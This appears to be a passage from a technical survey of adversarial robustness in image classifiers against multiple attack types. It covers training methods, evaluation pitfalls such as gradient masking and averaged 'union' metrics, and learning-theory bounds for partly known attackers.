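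A model can be too robust and still score well on test data. Consider a simple task in which the true class is the sign of one feature, which is always $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. In the collected data, a second feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the class 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second feature has about 95% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.99. But a change just above 0.5 to the first feature can reverse the true class, and the classifier's prediction would stay the same. The test set contains no such examples, so these errors don't lower the test score.

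The experiment used MNIST because at the time it was the only image task on which models resisted large changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which $\ell_\infty$ noise of 25/255 reliably misled people on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. That is about three times the usual limit of 8/255, so the problem is less pressing for such images.

### Choosing a better perturbation set

The conflict comes from requiring the same answer across a whole ball. A classifier that always agreed with people would make neither mistake, so this conflict is not a limit on classifiers, unlike the cross-conflicts between an $\ell_1$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) answers Tramèr and colleagues by splitting the ball into images that keep the true class and images that change it. Requiring a constant answer only on the images that keep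 the true class removes the contradiction.

Others let the radius vary from input to input. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) attributes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to using one radius everywhere. Suppose there are examples of class 0 at position 0 and of class 1 at positions 1 and 10. A common radius must stay below 0.5 to keep the first two apart, so the example at 10 is also protected only against shifts smaller than 0.5. If each example instead gets a radius just under half its distance to the nearest example of another class, the one at 10 is protected against shifts of almost 5. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) found the same problem in photographs, where a limit of 8/255 was too large for some CIFAR-10 images and unnecessarily small for others.

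Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, give this approach a theoretical basis. They define a robust loss whose radius adapts to the data, and use it to add altered copies of the training examples. They prove that if every input has one definite label, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example still approaches the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows.

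These methods estimate the right set of alterations from labelled examples, and the estimate can be wrong where examples are scarce. By the argument about distances above, finding a perfect set would require the same knowledge as building a perfect classifier. Shrinking the set also does not restrict the attacker, who can still make the alterations the defender left out.

Whether the defender should exclude a change from the set of perturbations depends on what counts as the correct answer. If the task is to read the digit an image now shows, the correct label for a 3 redrawn as a 5 is 5, and the defender should exclude that change. If a forger redraws a 3 on a cheque as a 5, the bank wants the original amount, so the change belongs in the set. If the redrawn digit is identical to a genuine 5, the two conflict, and no classifier can label both correctly.

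## How trained image models fare against several attacks

Most image classifiers have no certificates, so researchers estimate their robustness by attacking them. The accuracy they measure is an upper bound on the classifier's worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack within the same limits might fool it on more images.

### Training on several attacks at once

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, an attack alters a batch of training images to raise the network's loss, and the network learns from the altered images with their correct labels. Tramèr and Boneh extended this to several attacks in 2019. Their "max" strategy runs every attack on each image and trains on the version with the highest loss, to lower the union error. Their "avg" strategy trains on all the versions, to lower the average error.

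Training against a weak attack gives no robustness, so a better $\ell_1$ attack was also needed. The steepest $\ell_1$ step puts the whole change on a single pixel value, which makes an ordinary gradient attack very slow. The new attack, SLIDE, picks the pixel values with the largest gradients, moves each by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss, and then brings the total change back within the limit.

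"Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations" reports results for networks trained on MNIST against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. For both data sets, it also reports results for training against $\ell_\infty$ noise combined with rotations and shifts. These networks usually had 5 to 10 percentage points more error than networks trained and tested on one attack. The gap was much larger for the MNIST network trained against all three norms.

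### Gradient masking

That MNIST network seemed to resist gradient attacks, but its accuracy was only 52% under gradient-free attacks. A gradient attack calculates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, then adjusts the pixel values accordingly. If the loss barely responds to tiny changes, the gradient doesn't show how to adjust them, even when a slightly larger change would cause an error. This is called gradient masking. Gradient-free attacks use only the network's outputs, so a flat gradient does not stop them.

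Gradient masking is easy on MNIST because nearly all the pixels are black or white. A network can resist an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.3 by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1, since a black pixel raised to 0.3 goes back to 0. Rounding also makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. An $\ell_1$ attacker can still push a few pixels past 0.5, but can't use the gradient to choose which ones.

Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks did resist those attacks, but much of their apparent resistance to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks came from gradient masking. Training on all three norms did not correct this, because the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks used in training also followed the gradient and so missed the damaging images that the network needed to learn from.

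Researchers now mostly test with AutoAttack, a fixed set of three gradient attacks and one gradient-free attack. According to *Auto-ART*, AutoAttack's creators used it to retest more than 50 defended models and measured lower accuracy than first reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. A later attack, designed for networks where one part of the loss dominates the gradient, found more errors than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

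### Nine attacks at twenty strengths

In 2023 Dai and colleagues released MultiRobustBench, a benchmark with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, and evaluated 16 models on it. Each model faced 180 tests. *Auto-ART* reports that worst-case accuracy was below that of random guessing, even though average accuracy across attacks had been improving.

Overlap between classes cannot explain an accuracy below 10% on CIFAR-10. The dataset has ten equally common classes, so a program that always answers "cat" is right 10% of the time whatever the attackers do. If a network's accuracy under attack is 2%, at least 8 points of its error are avoidable. The strongest attacks in the benchmark may still prevent any classifier from doing much better than 10%.

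### Union accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Some current results build on the training method that Jiang and Singh (2024) introduced in *RAMP*. They noticed that a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks loses much of its robustness to them after one pass of further training on $\ell_1$ attacks. Their method makes an $\ell_\infty$ and an $\ell_1$ version of each image and trains on the more damaging one. If the network still classifies the $\ell_\infty$ version correctly, a penalty also pulls its predictions on the $\ell_1$ version towards those on the $\ell_\infty$ version. *S2O* adds a second penalty, which discourages correlations between the network's weights.

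Zhang and Wang use specialists instead. They train one network against $\ell_1$ attacks and another against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and connect the two sets of weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, by a curve:

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\omega+t^2\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1 .$$

Training adjusts $\omega$ until networks all along the curve resist the three attacks reasonably well. The specialists are then four networks taken from the curve, which share all but three layers.

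The table gives accuracies under AutoAttack. ImageNet-100 is a set of larger photographs in 100 classes.

| Method | Data set | Limits ($\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$) | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP with S2O | CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| RAMP with S2O | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |
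| Robust CurveMoE | CIFAR-100 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 58.3% | 19.7% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 18.2% |
| Robust CurveMoE | ImageNet-100 | 4/255, 2, 75 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 54.3% | 67.6% | 39.7% |

The rows use different limits and data, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Each gain over the previous best is small. The S2O penalty raised RAMP's union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% in the first setting and from 37.1% to 37.5% in the second. Zhang and Wang's method beat their strongest baseline by a little over two points in each of their settings. Using specialists in five layers instead of three raised the method's union accuracy further, to 19.5% and 42.9%.

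In every row, union accuracy is within about two points of accuracy in the weakest norm. As with the certified networks, the most harmful attack succeeds on nearly every image on which any attack succeeds.

Leaving an attack out of training can lower accuracy by much more than these gains. E-AT, which trains only on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, reached a union accuracy of 25.5% in the second CIFAR-10 setting, compared with 35.6% for the max strategy. The convex hull from the discussion of certificates may explain this gap. At these $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits, the hull contains all $\ell_2$ changes only up to 0.61, so an $\ell_2$ limit of 1.5 allows changes well beyond those used in training.

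The Robust CurveMoE figures are probably too high. Zhang and Wang also ran an $\ell_\infty$ attack that steers the router towards the $\ell_1$ specialist and makes that specialist fail. Accuracy fell to 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100, below the union accuracies in the table. Zhang and Wang do not restate the perturbation limit for this attack, but if it was the usual one, the true union accuracies can be no higher than these two.

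The same experiment shows that standard tests can be misleading. When Zhang and Wang allowed more specialised experts on ImageNet-100, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 47.5% under the standard $\ell_\infty$ test but fell from 38.2% to 15.7% under the attack on the router.

### When "union" means an average

In the table, an image counts towards union accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all three attacks. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, use "union" for the mean of the accuracies against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. Their best CIFAR-10 network has accuracies of 53.29% and 68.07% respectively, and they report a union of 60.68%. The share of images it classifies correctly under both attacks cannot exceed the lower accuracy, 53.29%. This share could be as low as 21.36% if the two attacks succeeded on entirely different images, but it is probably near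 the top of this range, because the union accuracy of other networks is close to their lowest accuracy against a single attack.

Averaging can also change which method looks better. The same comparison includes RAMP and an older method called MSD, which chooses the most damaging norm at every step of the attack. On the larger of the two tested networks, MSD has accuracies of 46.65% and 67.12%, and RAMP has 50.00% and 58.92%. MSD has the higher mean, 56.89% to 54.46%, but its true union accuracy is at most 46.65%, while RAMP's could be as high as 50.00%.

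### How training on one attack affects the others

Wang, Wei and colleagues measured these side effects in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2026, first posted in 2025). They took a CIFAR-10 network that already resisted $\ell_\infty$ attacks and trained it further on one attack after another, with three passes through the data for each. These included attacks based on the three norms and visible distortions such as fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression. They measured accuracy against all the attacks before and after each round.

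Over all pairs of a training attack and a test attack, the gains and losses summed to −35.5 percentage points. The average loss per pair was therefore small, but individual pairs differed widely:

- Training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks helped against $\ell_2$ attacks, while training on $\ell_2$ attacks hurt accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.
- Training on attacks with norm limits helped against most of the distortions, but training on most distortions reduced robustness in the norms.
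- Training on Gabor noise, a striped pattern, helped against many other attacks. Training on JPEG compression did the most overall harm.
- Training on pixelation made the network worse against pixelation itself.

An attack cannot be in cross-conflict with itself, so the pixelation result must come from the training. Wang and colleagues suggest that three passes were too few for training to converge. The starting network may also explain part of the difference between $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, since it had already been trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and so had more robustness to them to lose.

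Their analysis of two attacks explains how such losses can occur without any conflict in the data. Let $\bar L$ be the average training loss over both attacks, and suppose that training on one of them changes the network's weights by $\Delta\theta$. Then, approximately,

$$\Delta\bar L\;\le\;-\|\nabla\bar L\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi+\tfrac12\lambda\|\Delta\theta\|^2 ,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the gradient of $\bar L$ and the gradient for the attack in use, and $\lambda$ measures how sharply $\bar L$ curves. If the angle is below 90 degrees, a small enough step lowers the average loss. The second term grows with the square of the step, so a long run of training on one attack can undo the gain.

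This is a reason to switch attacks often. Their method draws one attack at each step, favouring those whose use in training has recently lowered the loss, both against themselves and against the other attacks. With 21 attacks, it took about 2,400 seconds, compared with 47,000 for the avg strategy, which runs all 21 at every step. On CIFAR-10, accuracy barely differed between six ways of choosing or combining the attacks, with weighted averages between 51.2% and 52.1%, up from 33.5% before the extra training.

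Giving some attacks more weight led to a modest trade-off. When Wang and colleagues raised the weight of each of the three norm attacks from 1 to 12, average accuracy against those attacks rose from 50.4% to 53.2%, while average accuracy against the other 18 attacks fell from 53.0% to 49.2%. The union accuracy over all 21 attacks could be far lower than these averages.

### How much of the loss is a true limit

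A low union accuracy could result from overlapping classes, a network design that cannot express a better classifier, a training method that fails to find one, or too little data. Weak evaluation makes accuracy look too high, so it cannot explain a low result. Only overlap limits every possible classifier. None of the papers above computes the optimal loss on its data set against the union of attacks, so their union accuracies cannot be compared with the limit that overlap imposes.

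As noted earlier, the distances between CIFAR-10 images suggest that the union limit on the training images is close to 0 for perturbations of up to 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, 1.5 in $\ell_2$ and 12 in $\ell_1$. The most common perturbation sizes in this literature are the same except in $\ell_2$, where the maximum is 0.5, so the union limit for them can be no higher.

Trained networks nevertheless make many errors at these limits. Jiang and Singh trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, against $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone, and it reached 48.3% accuracy against them. Their best ResNet-18 for all three norms had a union accuracy of 44.6%. Most of the error in this case comes from failing to resist a single attacker, since the error was already 51.7% with one attacker and defending against two more raised it by only 3.7 points.

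Comparing training images with new ones helps to separate the other causes. *S2O* reports that an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 62.3% accuracy on its training images under a standard $\ell_\infty$ gradient attack, and 52.8% on test images. The attack's changes have an $\ell_2$ length of at most 1.74, and Dai and colleagues found no loss at a limit of 2.0, so the optimal loss on the training images is essentially 0. The 37.7% error on those images therefore cannot come from overlap or a shortage of data. It must come from the network's design or its training, though this comparison does not show which. The other 9.6 points of error appear only on new images. More data might reduce them, but some could also come from overlap that the training images do not reveal.

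Better training methods have so far made a modest difference on small networks. The table gives the union accuracies that Jiang and Singh report for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at the common limits.

| Training method | Clean | Union |
|---|---|---|
| avg strategy (2019) | 84.6% | 40.1% |
| one attack at random for each step | 83.9% | 40.4% |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.4% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 43.9% |
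| max strategy (2019) | 80.4% | 44.0% |
| RAMP (2024) | 81.2% | 44.6% |

Repeated runs of one method vary by about 0.7 points, so the best method of 2024 is hardly distinguishable from the max strategy of 2019 in union accuracy. A method that nobody has tried could still do much better.

Larger networks with extra training data did better. Starting from such networks, RAMP reached 52.9% with a medium-sized one and 53.3% with a much larger one, so size added little once extra data were used. *S2O* lists older results for $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone, which also suggest that data matter more than size. A medium-sized network trained with a million generated images reached 60.7%, while a larger one trained without them reached 57.2%. These networks also differed in their training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data.

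Even this partial reasoning is unavailable for the other data sets, which have neither a computed union limit nor a comparable distance calculation. Union accuracy is 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, and Jiang and Singh's best network reached 29.1% on full ImageNet in 2024. The errors could come from overlap, from the models or from both, and these causes cannot be separated using the published measurements.

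## Learning when the attackers are only partly known

Computing the optimal loss requires knowing both the data and the attackers. A defender usually has only a sample of the data and may not know who will attack. The defender therefore also has to ask how many examples, or encounters with attackers, it takes to get close to the lowest possible robust error.

Learning theorists usually fix a class $H$ of classifiers, such as all neural networks with the same architecture, and compare the learner with the best classifier in $H$. The lowest robust error in the class, written $R^*(H)$, can be higher than the optimal loss $L^*$.

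### The VC and Littlestone dimensions

When nobody attacks, the VC dimension of a class of classifiers determines how many random examples a learner needs in the worst case. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of classifiers that answer "stop" above a threshold on a line and "go" below it has VC dimension 1. These classifiers can give a single input either label, but none of them can label the lower of two inputs "stop" and the higher one "go".

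The Littlestone dimension applies when an opponent chooses the inputs and the learner labels them one at a time, seeing the correct answer after each. It is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on even the best learner, provided that some member of the class fits all the answers. With 1,024 possible thresholds, the opponent can always pick an input in the middle of the remaining thresholds and declare the learner's answer wrong. Each mistake halves the number of thresholds left, so the opponent can force 10 mistakes. If the threshold can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the halving never ends. The Littlestone dimension is then infinite, as *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) points out, although the VC dimension is still 1.

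### A fixed number of altered versions

Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, study an attacker who can turn each input into one of $k$ altered versions. They treat the problem as a game in which the learner minimises the expected error and the attacker maximises it, so that the value of the game is the optimal error rate. Their algorithm learns a near-optimal member of $H$ from clean examples, using a routine that finds the member of $H$ with the fewest errors on a given data set.

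Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, also limit the attacker to $k$ versions. If some member of $H$ makes no robust errors, their bound on the number of examples needed for a robust error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $d\log k/\varepsilon$, up to smaller logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$.

The factor $\log k$ comes from counting the possible labellings of the inputs. If each of $n$ examples has $k$ versions, there are $nk$ inputs, and a class of VC dimension $d$ can label them in at most about $(enk/d)^d$ ways. The number of examples needed to rule out the bad labellings grows with the logarithm of this count, $d\log(enk/d)$.

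Adding attackers changes this bound little if only one of them acts on each input. If two attackers can each produce 1,000 versions of an input, together they can produce at most 2,000, which makes $\log k$ about 10% larger than for one attacker. If both change the same input in turn, they may produce a million versions, which doubles $\log k$. For an attacker who can make any change within a norm limit, $k$ is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

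### Perturbation sets of any size

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that for some classes of VC dimension 1, every learning method that must pick a member of $H$ can fail, however much data it has. This includes picking the member with the fewest robust errors on the training examples, which adversarial training approximates. They also found a method that works by combining members of $H$, but its guarantee could require a number of examples exponential in $d$.

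*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) removed this exponential growth by using bagging, which trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Voting helps because the classifiers can fail on different perturbations. Suppose each of 100 classifiers misreads a stop sign under only one sticker pattern, and the pattern is different for each. An attacker can fool any one of them, but no pattern changes more than one of the 100 votes.

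Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that with $m$ training examples, their method returns a classifier $\hat h$ that satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\hat h)\le R^*(H)+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*(H)\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right),$$

where $C$ is the same constant for every problem. If $R^*(H)=0$, the number of examples needed for a robust error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. Otherwise, getting within $\varepsilon$ of $R^*(H)$ takes at most a number proportional to $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. Up to constant factors, both match the worst case without any attacker. Montasser obtained the same result for $R^*(H)=0$ slightly earlier, and a slightly weaker one for the general case.

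The size of the perturbation sets does not appear in the bound, and the proof for $R^*(H)=0$ shows why. It leaves out each training example in turn and counts the number $q$ of examples on which the vote then makes a robust error.

1. For each such example, pick one altered version that the vote gets wrong. At least half of the classifiers trained without the example are wrong there.
2. Every classifier trained with the example is right there, because it makes no robust errors on its own training data. A classifier that is wrong on certain examples must therefore have been trained without all of them.
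3. At least 1/16 of all subsets of the training data produce classifiers that are wrong on at least $q/5$ of the $q$ examples. Any one pattern of that many errors can come from at most a share $2^{-q/5}$ of the subsets, so there must be at least $2^{q/5}/16$ different patterns.
4. A class of VC dimension $d$ can produce only about $(eq/d)^d$ patterns. This is enough only if $q\le60d$.

Only one altered version of each example enters the count, so the number of other versions the attackers could have chosen doesn't matter. The average robust error after training on $m-1$ examples is therefore at most $60d/m$. For $d=10$, about 60,000 examples guarantee an average below 1%.

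Montasser's method needs a number of training runs proportional to the dual VC dimension $d^*$, a related measure that equals $d$ for linear classifiers but can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$. For some classes, a learner that can use $H$ only through a robust training routine must run that routine at least $d^*$ times, however much data it has. With $d=10$, this can mean 2,047 runs, whereas three are enough without an attacker.

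Both papers assume two classes, independent examples from one distribution, and full knowledge of the perturbation sets. They also assume a training routine that finds the exact minimum, which neural network training does not guarantee. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would reduce the gap between robustness on training data and on new data.

### Whether more attackers require more data

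The theorem covers any perturbation sets, so it also covers attackers who act separately, in turn, or on different parts of the input. Adding an attacker can raise the attainable error $R^*(H)$ but leaves $d$ unchanged. For the worst-case guarantee, adding attackers does not increase the amount of data needed as long as $R^*(H)$ stays at 0, but in general it can.

A higher attainable error $R^*(H)$ can itself increase the data needed to get close to it. With $d=10$, and ignoring constants and $\delta$, the bound requires about 1,000 examples to get within one percentage point of $R^*(H)$ if $R^*(H)$ is 0, but about 10,000 if it is 10%.

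On a particular distribution, a second attacker can raise the data needed even if the attainable error stays at 0. Suppose "go" inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and "stop" inputs between 0.6 and 1. One attacker can shift inputs up by at most 0.1, and another can shift them down by at most 0.1. Any threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 resists the first attacker, and any between 0.4 and 0.5 resists the second, but only 0.5 resists both. Let the learner apply the worst shifts to its training examples and put the threshold midway between the two classes. With 50 examples of each class, the chance of any error at all against the first attacker alone is below one in a million. Against both attackers, the average robust error is about 0.5%, and halving it takes twice as many examples. (This is a direct calculation, not a published result.)

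The example is consistent with the theorem, which compares the hardest distributions with and without an attacker. The distribution in the example is easy to learn without an attacker and harder with two. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that earlier work had proved that robust learning is harder for specific distributions.

Adding an attacker can also reduce the data needed. In the Gaussian task where an $\ell_1$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker are mutually exclusive, always answering $+1$ is optimal, so the learner needs no data.

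The choice of $H$ also matters, because at slightly different radii in that task, a non-linear classifier has a lower union error than any linear one. A defender who wants to approach $L^*$ against several attackers may therefore need a richer class, which usually has a larger $d$.

### Attackers whose abilities are unknown

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro's *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* considers a defender who does not know the perturbation set. In one version of the problem, the attacker keeps trying to fool the deployed classifier. After each successful attack, the defender sees the altered input and its true label, and can update the classifier.

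If some classifier in $H$ resists the attacker completely, the number of successful attacks against the best online learner is at most the Littlestone dimension of $H$. This is because each successful attack is a mistake in the online game, and the robust classifier fits all the revealed labels. The bound holds for any perturbation set, even if the attacker adapts to the learner.

They also prove a lower bound that depends on $T$, the largest number of thresholds that $H$ contains. $H$ contains $k$ thresholds if $k$ of its classifiers each change their answer at a different one of $k$ inputs arranged in a row. For some distribution, every learner can face an attacker who succeeds at least $\tfrac12\log_2(T-1)$ times. With 1,024 thresholds, this means at least 5 successful attacks, while the upper bound is 10. The gap between the two bounds can be far larger for other classes.

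The lower bound holds even if the learner knows the distribution of clean data exactly. For example, suppose every clean "go" input is at 0 and every clean "stop" input is at 1. The attacker can move "go" inputs up to a secret point and "stop" inputs down to just above it. The learner can't locate this point from clean examples. If the attacker always attacks just beyond the learner's threshold, the learner finds out from each success only which side of the threshold the secret point is on. A learner who knew the perturbation sets could put the threshold in the right place immediately.

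A defender may prefer to finish training before releasing the classifier. Suppose a program, given any classifier and example, either returns a damaging alteration or confirms that none exists. The defender can then go through the training examples repeatedly, pass every damaging alteration to an online learner, and stop after a full pass that finds none. The process ends because the number of damaging alterations found is at most the Littlestone dimension. If there are several attackers, the defender can write one such program for each and run them all on every example.

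This method also needs a number of examples proportional to the Littlestone dimension. A more complicated method needs a number of examples that depends only on $d$ and $d^*$, but the number of calls it made to the attack program was originally exponential in both. Montasser shows that bagging reduces the number of calls to a polynomial in $d$ and $d^*$, multiplied by the Littlestone dimension. The lower bound of $\tfrac12\log_2(T-1)$ also applies to these calls.

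Real attack programs miss some damaging alterations. The defender can still train against such a program by updating the classifier until one version survives a long enough series of attacks. The resulting guarantee covers future attacks by the same program, but a stronger program may still succeed.

### One attacker from a known list

A defender may have a list of possible attackers without knowing which one is real. Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, studies this case with a finite list $G$. In each round, the learner labels an altered input and then sees the original input and its true label. Let $L$ be the number of mistakes that the true attacker could force on the best learner who knew its perturbation sets from the start. Some member of $H$ must again be robustly correct in every round. The algorithm works as follows:

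1. Create one expert for each attacker on the list. Each expert runs the best online method for its own attacker.
2. Answer with the majority of the experts.
3. After each round, remove every expert that was wrong.
4. When no experts are left, bring them all back and start a new phase.

Each mistake by the majority removes at least half of the remaining experts, so a phase contains at most $\log_2|G|+1$ mistakes. The true attacker's expert is wrong at most $L$ times, so at most $L$ phases end. The last phase keeps that expert and therefore has at most $\log_2|G|$ mistakes. The total is at most

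$$(L+1)\log_2|G|+L .$$

(The paper prints this bound without the final $L$. For a list of one attacker that would mean no mistakes at all, when there can be $L$.)

If $L=5$, the learner makes at most 29 mistakes with 16 possible attackers and at most 53 with 256. Each doubling of the list adds six to this bound. Ashkezari also gives a randomised method whose expected number of mistakes is at most $L_{\max}+O(\sqrt{L_{\max}\log|G|}+\log|G|)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest value of $L$ for any attacker on the list. This second bound grows more slowly than the first for long lists, but it is useless if $L_{\max}$ is infinite.

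Feedback can make a large difference when attackers are mutually exclusive. In the earlier example, attacker A shifts the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) horizontally, and attacker B shifts them vertically. Any classifier chosen in advance has a union error of at least one half. But if the same attacker acts in every round, a learner who knew which one it was would make no mistakes, so $L=0$ and the bound allows at most one mistake. At the input (1, 0), A's expert answers class 0 and B's expert answers class 1, so the learner can identify the attacker from the true label. If A and B can both appear, no classifier is robust to both, and the guarantee does not apply.

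The assumption that the learner sees each original input is strong, since a company that finds a photograph of a tampered sign may never see the original sign. Ashkezari leaves open whether learning is possible without this assumption. The online method of Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro needs only the altered input and its label.

### Attackers who arrive over time

Defenders often learn of new attacks after deployment and train the existing network further, which can undo its robustness to older attacks. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues aim to keep the union loss against all known attacks low, with a looser limit during a short grace period after each new attack appears.

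Their main theorem concerns a network's logits, the scores it gives to the classes before it picks an answer. Let $g(x)$ be the list of logits for input $x$, and let $\mathcal L_1\ge\mathcal L_2$ be the network's average losses against two attackers. With high probability over $n$ random examples,

$$\mathcal L_1-\mathcal L_2\le \frac Mn\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\max_{x'\in N_1(x_i)}\|g(x')-g(x_i)\|_2+\max_{x'\in N_2(x_i)}\|g(x')-g(x_i)\|_2\Big)+D .$$

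Here $M$ limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and $D$ allows for sampling error and shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The proof compares the two attackers' altered versions of the same input. Their losses differ by at most $M$ times the distance between their logits, and that distance is at most the sum of their distances from the clean logits. (The printed value of $D$ is too small by a factor of two, because the difference between two losses can be positive or negative.)

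The theorem suggests training the network so that attacks move its logits less. The training loss therefore includes a penalty on the largest movement found for the attack in use. In the main experiment, a CIFAR-10 network first learned to resist $\ell_2$ attacks, then small spatial distortions, then $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and finally changes of colour. At each update, one method drew a single known attack for each batch, favouring attacks with high recent error. The table gives the union accuracy over the attacks known at each stage, with the max strategy for comparison.

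| Newest attack | One attack per batch | The same with the penalty | Max strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| spatial distortion | 48.1% | 55.8% | 51.3% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 29.0% | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| colour | 29.4% | 34.9% | 36.0% |

The penalty had its largest effect on an attack the network had not yet been trained on. When the network had trained on $\ell_2$ attacks alone, its accuracy against spatial distortions was 48.2% with the penalty and 2.1% without it. Clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.4%.

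The penalty also reduced forgetting. When the network then trained on spatial distortions alone, its accuracy against $\ell_2$ attacks fell by 8 points with the penalty and by 24 points without it. Revisiting old attacks was still necessary. Networks that trained only on the newest attack at each stage had a final union accuracy of 19.2% with the penalty and 2.5% without it.

How much computing time the penalty saves depends on the comparison. Training with the penalty took 26.9 hours over all four stages, about the same as the max strategy, but the last update took 3.4 hours instead of 8.5. Retraining from scratch on all four attacks with the max strategy took 61 hours and reached a slightly higher union accuracy of 37.4%. Training from scratch also did better than updating on the two other data sets tested.

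*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) instead uses routers to combine specialised experts as new attacks arrive and reports better results than earlier methods on several attack sequences. An obvious risk of this design is attacks on the router, like those on Robust CurveMoE.

The theorem gives a defender less assurance than the experiment might suggest, because it limits only the gap between two losses, and both losses can be high. For example, a network that gives every input the same logits has no gap but does no better than guessing. The bound also includes the new attacker's effect on the logits, which training on older attacks may not reduce. In a test with 12 attacks, a network trained with the penalty on $\ell_2$ attacks alone had a union accuracy of 5.9%, up from 0.1% but still worse than guessing.

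The theorem's assumptions are also restrictive. The loss must be bounded and change gradually with the logits. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is unbounded above unless the logits are limited, and the error rate jumps whenever the network's answer changes. The examples must also be independent of the network, which rules out its training images. The theorem compares two attacks on one network, so it does not limit how much robustness a network loses when further training changes its weights.

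Cross-conflicts limit what the penalty can achieve. Because the two attackers reach the same altered input, the clean logits of the two examples differ by at most the sum of the two attacks' logit movements. If both movements were zero, the network would give the two clean examples the same answer.

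## What the limits imply for the design of reliable systems

The optimal loss is a limit on classifiers for one particular problem. The inputs are fixed, the classifier must answer every one of them, and it does not know which attacker it faces. A designer can sometimes change one of these conditions, at a price. The two-point example is small enough to work out both the gain and the price. Its classes sit at (0, 0) and (1, 1), attacker A shifts points horizontally, attacker B shifts them vertically, and the union limit is one half because either class can end up at (1, 0) or (0, 1). (The calculations on this example are direct ones, not published results.)

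### Identifying the attacker

If the designer knows who is attacking, the classifier can use the coordinate that this attacker cannot change, and the error is 0.

The input alone cannot show which attacker changed it, because at (1, 0) identifying the attacker is equivalent to identifying the class. That information has to come from a separate signal, such as an access log or a tamper seal. Even an imperfect signal can help. If it identifies the right attacker 80% of the time, whichever attacker acts, a classifier that relies on it has an error of at most 20%. If the attackers can also forge the signal, the limit returns to one half.

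Maini and colleagues try to identify the type of attack from the input, then pass the input to a specialist trained against that type. In 2022 their system beat earlier defences by over 5% against the union of three norm attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They argue that the attacker faces a trade-off between fooling the first stage and fooling the specialist. The two-point example has no such trade-off, because a single move to (1, 0) fools both. This kind of defence can work where cross-conflicts are rare, but it cannot remove them.

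Telling attacks apart is also difficult in practice. *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reported an accuracy of just over 40% for eight types of attack on ImageNet, using 25 examples of each, compared with 12.5% for guessing. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) treats the router itself as a target and notes that any change to the input reaches both the router and the experts.

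### Relying on known frequencies

Suppose A carries out 90% of attacks. A classifier that always uses the vertical coordinate is wrong only when B attacks, so its error is 10%. But if the attackers find this out and all switch to B's method, the error rises to 100%.

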